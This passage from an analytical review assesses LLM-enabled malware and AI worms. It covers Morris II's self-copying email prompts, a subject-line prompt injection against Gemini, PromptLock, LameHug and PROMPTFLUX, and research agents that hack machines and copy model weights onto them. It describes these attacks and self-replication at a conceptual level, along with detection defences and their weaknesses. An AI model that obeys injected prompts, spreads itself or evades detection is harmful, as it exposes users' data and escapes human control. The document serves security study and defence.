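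The worm is also poorly suited to stealing data. Its prompt controls what the model writes, but the email program decides where the message goes, so the stolen data reaches other users and never the attacker. In the revised paper, the stated aim is to embarrass the victims. Part of the team later got around this limit in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025). They sent an email with instructions in its subject line to a Gmail account. Google's Gemini assistant then opened a web address that contained the subject of one of the user's emails, which sent the data to a server of the attacker's choosing. This attack targeted a commercial product, but it didn't copy itself. The paper describes a worm only as something attackers could build on it.

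*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2025), the version published at the computer-security conference CCS, renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each infected assistant compromises 20 others within one to three days, depending on how many emails people send. At the earlier rate of one copy per five emails, 20 copies would take 100 emails, and each copy would have to reach a different person with a vulnerable assistant. The code released with this version also includes an end-to-end demonstration on Gemini in Google Workspace, which shows that the worm can work beyond home-made assistants but not how often it would spread there.

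Companies have since replaced all the models in the 2024 and January 2025 experiments, so the success rates are weak evidence about current assistants. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced the attack with Falcon3, an open model from December 2024, on a collection of Hillary Clinton's emails. The worm's text was close to messages about Libya by the measure the assistant uses to fetch emails, which is another sign that the worm's chance of being fetched depends on what people are writing about.

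Other researchers have taken up the idea of a prompt that copies itself. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that such prompts can spread between agents within a single system, and *AgentWorm* (2026) cites Morris II as a forerunner of its attack on networks of agents. The security organisation MITRE now lists the technique in its ATLAS catalogue as *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that Morris II showed that such a worm was feasible, but did not spread through public email systems.

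### The Virtual Donkey

The revised paper also proposes a defence called the Virtual Donkey. An infected reply has to repeat the worm's prompt, whereas a normal reply rarely repeats long passages from old emails. The Virtual Donkey therefore compares the model's output with each email in the input, using three standard measures of shared wording. A small classifier uses the highest scores to determine whether to warn the user. This is fast and takes little computing power because it needs no further call to a language model.

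The detector raised false alarms on 1.5% of clean Enron emails when its threshold was set to catch every worm. As long as worms are rare, nearly every warning will be false, and users may learn to click past them. The user also still decides whether to send, although the first version of the paper had argued that relying on people to make up for a system's weaknesses was bad practice.

The appendix gives less encouraging results for the Virtual Donkey than the abstract, which describes the defence as robust to a different set of emails. On the Clinton emails, it caught 94% of worms at its default threshold and raised false alarms on 12% of clean emails. Catching every worm would have meant flagging 86% of the clean ones. It did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, catching 99% of worms with 3% false alarms, but catching the rest would have meant flagging almost half of the clean emails.

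"Here Comes the AI Worm" does not test its defence against attackers who know how it works and adapt. Such attackers might evade it, because it looks for shared wording and, according to the paper, an altered copy of the prompt can have the same effect. The 2025 version of the defence, now called DonkeyRail, again catches every worm in the main test, with 1.7% false alarms and a delay of at most 38.3 milliseconds.

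An assistant could also store emails only from known senders. That would stop the attacker's first email, but every later copy comes from someone the recipient may well know. Keeping all new mail out of the database would stop this kind of worm, but the assistant then couldn't draw on recent correspondence.

### Synthetic Cancer

Zimmerman and Zollikofer's Synthetic Cancer, also from 2024, is much closer to BlackMamba. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* describes it as a prototype that uses a language model to rewrite its source code each time it replicates, to evade signature-based detection. It also uses the model to read the victim's earlier emails and write convincing replies with the infected program attached.

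Synthetic Cancer always spreads by email attachment, though its model changes the code and writes the bait. The recipient doesn't need an AI assistant but has to open the attachment, so the attack is not zero-click. Security software can also scan the attached file and watch the program run. Morris II has no such file or program, but it can spread only between people whose assistants store and reuse their mail. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) went further, with a worm whose model works out a new way into each machine.

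## Did the malware of 2025 and 2026 match what the prototypes had led people to expect?

BlackMamba and Morris II led people to expect malware that would get code or commands from a language model while it ran, use different code each time, work without a server run by the attacker, escape detection and spread without human help. Real malware could do any one of these without the others, so each expectation needs to be checked separately.

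Three programs discovered in 2025 offer the best comparison. LameHug, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, reached Ukrainian officials by email and collected documents. PromptLock looked like criminal ransomware but was a university prototype. PROMPTFLUX was an unfinished program intended to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite itself repeatedly.

| Expectation | LameHug | PromptLock | PROMPTFLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
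| Code or commands from a model at run time | Yes, Windows commands | Yes, whole scripts | Yes, but one version never used them |
| Different code each time | Not reported | Yes, in the laboratory | Intended |
| No attacker's server | No | No, as tested | None described |
| Escape from detection | Not shown | Not tested against a security product | Not shown |
| Spread without human help | No | No | Copies itself to shared and removable drives |

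### LameHug

*APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from Ukraine's computer emergency response team (CERT-UA), describes attackers using a hijacked account to send government bodies emails that seemed to come from a ministry representative. The attachment contained a Python program packaged, like BlackMamba, as a stand-alone application.

LameHug sends plain-language descriptions of two tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model on the hosting platform Hugging Face, and runs the Windows commands it returns. One set of commands lists the computer's hardware, processes and network connections. The other copies Office, PDF and text files into a folder, and LameHug then uploads everything to the attackers. The attackers hosted their control servers on legitimate sites they had broken into.

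The attackers seem to have gained little from the model. LameHug's two requests, which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) prints in full, never change, and a competent programmer could have written the few commands they produce directly into the program. Leaving the commands out gives antivirus software less to recognise, but defenders can write a signature for the fixed requests instead. LameHug also runs whatever the model returns without checking it, and Google thinks it gets access to Hugging Face through stolen API tokens, which the platform can cancel.

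CERT-UA linked the emails to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian intelligence, with "moderate confidence". MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) makes the same attribution without qualification, and calls LameHug the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack. Google says only that this was the first time it had seen malware query an LLM in live operations. Check Point's backdoor had queried one in 2022, but only as a demonstration. Google also found newer samples with disguised code and a different way of contacting the server, so the attackers evidently thought the program worth developing. Neither Google nor CERT-UA reports what the malware stole.

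### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET had found it on VirusTotal but had never seen it used in an attack. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms that Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and his colleagues at New York University created it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they had uploaded it themselves during testing. ESET added a correction on 3 September but kept the words "first known".

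*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains prompts and a Lua interpreter but no finished attack code. The program asks an open model for Lua code, runs the code in memory, and has the model check the log and correct any failure. It uses this process to survey the computer, pick out valuable files, choose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and write a ransom note that names them. The researchers estimate that a full run would cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's prices.

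They tested it ten times on each of three machines: a Windows PC, a company server and a small industrial controller. Each held ten sensitive files among a few hundred ordinary ones. They used two open models from OpenAI. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, identified 69% of the sensitive files, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, identified 63%. Both did worst on the controller, where the important files were configurations rather than private data. No two pieces of generated code were identical, even for the same request on the same machine.

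Encryption was the weak point. The larger model always implemented the cipher correctly, but the smaller one, which ESET's samples used, did so in only one of eight runs that had appeared to succeed. An attacker could allow for most of the mistakes when decrypting, but a few might have made the files unrecoverable, and ransomware depends on victims believing that payment will restore their data. The larger model often refused to extract the contents of private files, but the attack continued without them.

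Using open models also meant that PromptLock needed a server run by the attacker, which BlackMamba had avoided by relying on OpenAI. Raz and colleagues ran the models on a separate machine with two large graphics processors because commercial services block malicious requests and close accounts.

Raz and colleagues argue that their program could run unnoticed because it didn't cause the bursts of disk activity typical of ransomware. Their evidence is weak, because the program encrypted only nine files in the run they monitored, and their recording of system calls didn't capture those files being written. They also ran no security product, and had excluded evading one from the project's scope. Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 told O'Flaherty (2025), in *AI Autopsy*, that more than a third of the leading scanners on VirusTotal detected PromptLock by November. However, ESET had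 already published PromptLock's fingerprints by then.

### PROMPTFLUX and later samples

In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found PROMPTFLUX, a script that displays a fake installer while it requests code from Gemini for evading antivirus software. In one version, the author had disabled the function that would have used Gemini's replies, so the program only logged them. In another, Gemini was to rewrite the whole program every hour and include the rewriting instructions in each new version. Morris II passes on its own instructions in the same way.

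Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device or network, and disabled the accounts behind it. Marcus Hutchins made a more basic objection, which Tony Gee of 3B Data Security relayed to O'Flaherty, that neither the program nor Gemini has the information needed to evade antivirus software. A current model can surely suggest some evasion techniques. But PROMPTFLUX, like BlackMamba, gives the model no information about which version a detector caught or why, so the model has no way to identify which techniques work.

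HONESTCUE, which Google found in September 2025, is closer to BlackMamba's design. It requests C# code from Gemini, then compiles and runs it in memory. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, that code only downloads and starts another piece of malware, so Gemini does not write the final payload. The request looks innocent out of context, which makes it hard for Gemini to refuse. Google suspected that the developer was a single person or small group still at the proof-of-concept stage.

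Two other programs avoid the weakness Hutchins found in CyberArk's design, which is that the model's owner can close the attacker's account. QUIETVAULT, which attackers have used in real operations, steals developers' login tokens and then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets, so the attacker needs no account, as with Morris II. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor, sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and receives instructions about where to tap. Google's tracker for May 2026 explains that PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new Gemini key from their own server if Google disables the old one, but this means giving up the idea of malware without a control server.

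### How much did these samples matter?

John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, told O'Flaherty that although most of this was experimental, "it's a step forward from hypothetical". LameHug proves him right in that serious attackers have used malware that calls a model, but it doesn't show that calling the model made the attack any better.

David Sancho of Trend Micro told O'Flaherty that the samples Google described were not much harder to detect than other malware and were more likely to fail, because each needs an outside service to respond correctly. He added that a call to Gemini would stand out on a network where nobody uses Gemini. That helps detect PROMPTFLUX, which calls Gemini, but not LameHug, which called Hugging Face. Such calls are also harder to spot at a company whose staff use these services every day.

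Recorded Future ranked AI malware on a five-level scale, covering cases up to November 2025. Level 1 covers experiments. At level 2, attackers use AI for supporting work such as writing code, and at level 3 they call a model during the attack. Level 4 systems plan and carry out several steps with a person involved, and level 5 systems run entire campaigns without one. The company put PromptLock and PROMPTFLUX at level 1 and LameHug at level 3. It put only one case at level 4, a disputed one in which Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and none at level 5. It also found no confirmed malware that brought its own model to the victim's computer.

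This is a useful corrective to a run of "first-ever" announcements, but the scale measures how much an attack relies on AI rather than how much harm it does. LameHug reaches level 3 by requesting a few routine commands. Ransomware written with AI would rank at level 2 even if it shut down a hospital.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) tries to measure how much of this malware reaches real targets. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples and found 12 of them on customers' protected machines. It classes most of the rest as research code, companies' tests of their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI name.

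The figure is weaker evidence about LLM-enabled malware than it seems, because "AI integration" included branding. A cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its filename counted. Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that a model probably helped to write, and the most widespread was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. The records from customers' machines also stop in June 2025, before CERT-UA reported LameHug, so they were more than a year old when the report came out in August 2026.

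Another problem with the method is that Unit 42 searched for each sample by its hash, a fingerprint of a file's exact contents. If a program rewrites itself, as PROMPTFLUX was supposed to, every new version has a new hash and the search misses it. The count would therefore be least reliable for the kind of malware that BlackMamba was meant to warn about, although there is no sign that much of it existed.

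Palo Alto says its products blocked every sample sent to its customers. Unit 42 concludes that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". That fits the 12 samples, but it is wrong about LameHug, which can't do its job without a model's response.

### Slopoly

In early 2026 IBM's security researchers found a backdoor on a server during a ransomware attack by a criminal group they call Hive0163. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* concludes that a language model probably wrote it, citing long comments, careful error handling and tidy variable names, the same sort of evidence HP had used in 2024. The names also made the script's purpose obvious, so either the model had no safeguards or the criminals had got past them.

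Slopoly reports to an ordinary control server every 30 seconds, collects commands and runs them. It doesn't call a language model. Its comments describe it as "polymorphic", but it can't change its own code. The program that generates it may give each copy new names and settings, as malware builders did long before LLMs. IBM called the script "mediocre at best", but it kept the group's access to the compromised server open for more than a week.

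The group already had other backdoors in place and added Slopoly late in the attack, apparently as a trial under real conditions. IBM could not recover the commands Slopoly ran, so its contribution is unknown. Still, an established ransomware group used AI-assisted malware in an attack that people directed. Neither BlackMamba nor Morris II depicted that, though Check Point's much less famous experiment of December 2022 came closer.

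IBM expects the main effect to be on speed and investigators' work. If criminals can write a new backdoor for each attack, defenders will find it harder to recognise a group by its tools. An IBM researcher told IT Brew (2026) that the malware's poor quality was "likely temporary".

Attackers have also used models to disguise malware before sending it. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, programs that attackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of harmless code, written by a model to hide the harmful part. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. The added code serves the same purpose as BlackMamba's changing code, but the attacker can test the result in advance and the malware needs no connection to a model.

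### The worm forecast

According to press reports in March 2024, the Morris II researchers expected AI worms to appear in the wild within two to three years, or by March 2027 at the latest. As of December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public case of a prompt copying itself from one real user's assistant to another's.

Hostile prompts have reached real AI tools, though. In 2025 a release of Amazon's coding assistant Q contained planted instructions to delete the user's local files and cloud systems. Recorded Future reports that errors kept the instructions from working properly. The instructions came with the software and were not designed to spread.

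One likely reason such worms have not appeared is that Morris II sends the stolen data to other users, which gives a criminal very little. QUIETVAULT takes a simpler approach. It uses the victim's own AI tools to search for files and posts what it finds in a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, where the attacker can get it.

### Worms that work out their own way in

The AI worm that has made the most progress is a program that can use a model, unlike Morris II, which is a prompt that takes over somebody's AI assistant. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto released it from a single machine into an isolated network with Linux, Windows and smart devices. Its model looks for a weakness in each new machine, tries to gain administrator access, then installs and starts another copy of the worm.

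The worm uses a freely available model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. It can run the model on suitable machines it has captured and let copies of itself on other machines use that model, so no commercial provider can cut it off. According to CleverHans, the laboratory's website, the worm exploited weaknesses including reused passwords and newly published flaws.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that in 15 seven-day runs on a network of 33 machines, on average the worm found 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm also read public security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended.

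*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports that single attempts to break in were still unreliable. The worm succeeded because its copies kept returning to difficult machines until something worked. These repeated attempts give defenders a lot of activity to notice, and the researchers did not try to make the worm stealthy. They also made the network vulnerable on purpose, so the 62% figure does not estimate what would happen in a company with a well-maintained network. Patching, cancelling stolen passwords and dividing a network into separate parts would still slow the worm down.

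David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the work, called it a "wake-up call" in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026). He said that older worms could only follow their designer's instructions, while this one can learn. He also expects AI to help defenders find and repair the same flaws.

A separate experiment a month earlier had an AI agent copy the model as well. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave agents web applications with known types of flaw. A successful agent broke in, found login details, and set up a working copy of an open model with its own instructions on the new machine. The copies could then attack further machines. The open model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, which copied Qwen's model rather than its own, succeeded in 81%, compared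 with 6% for the older Opus 4. The experiment avoided the problem of fitting a model onto an office laptop only by using servers with powerful graphics processors.

For *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI asked experts what would happen if this ability became widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the yearly damage they expected from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which policies on releasing and safeguarding models would reduce the risk most.

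### Who cites the prototypes?

BlackMamba had a documented influence on the project behind PromptLock. Raz and colleagues cite it in their introduction as an earlier case of malware that generates code as it runs, note that it came without a performance evaluation, and present their own evaluation as filling that gap. ESET, Google and Recorded Future then all discussed PromptLock, so BlackMamba contributed at least indirectly to the industry's debate in 2025. Morris II's influence is clearest in later research on self-copying prompts and in MITRE's catalogue entry for the technique.

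There is no documented link between the prototypes and real attackers. Google's and CERT-UA's accounts of LameHug mention neither BlackMamba nor Morris II, and Recorded Future's timeline of AI malware starts with another early experiment, MalTerminal, and omits BlackMamba. LameHug resembles BlackMamba in that both send a request to a model and run the reply, but that is the obvious way to build such a program, and Check Point had already done it in 2022.
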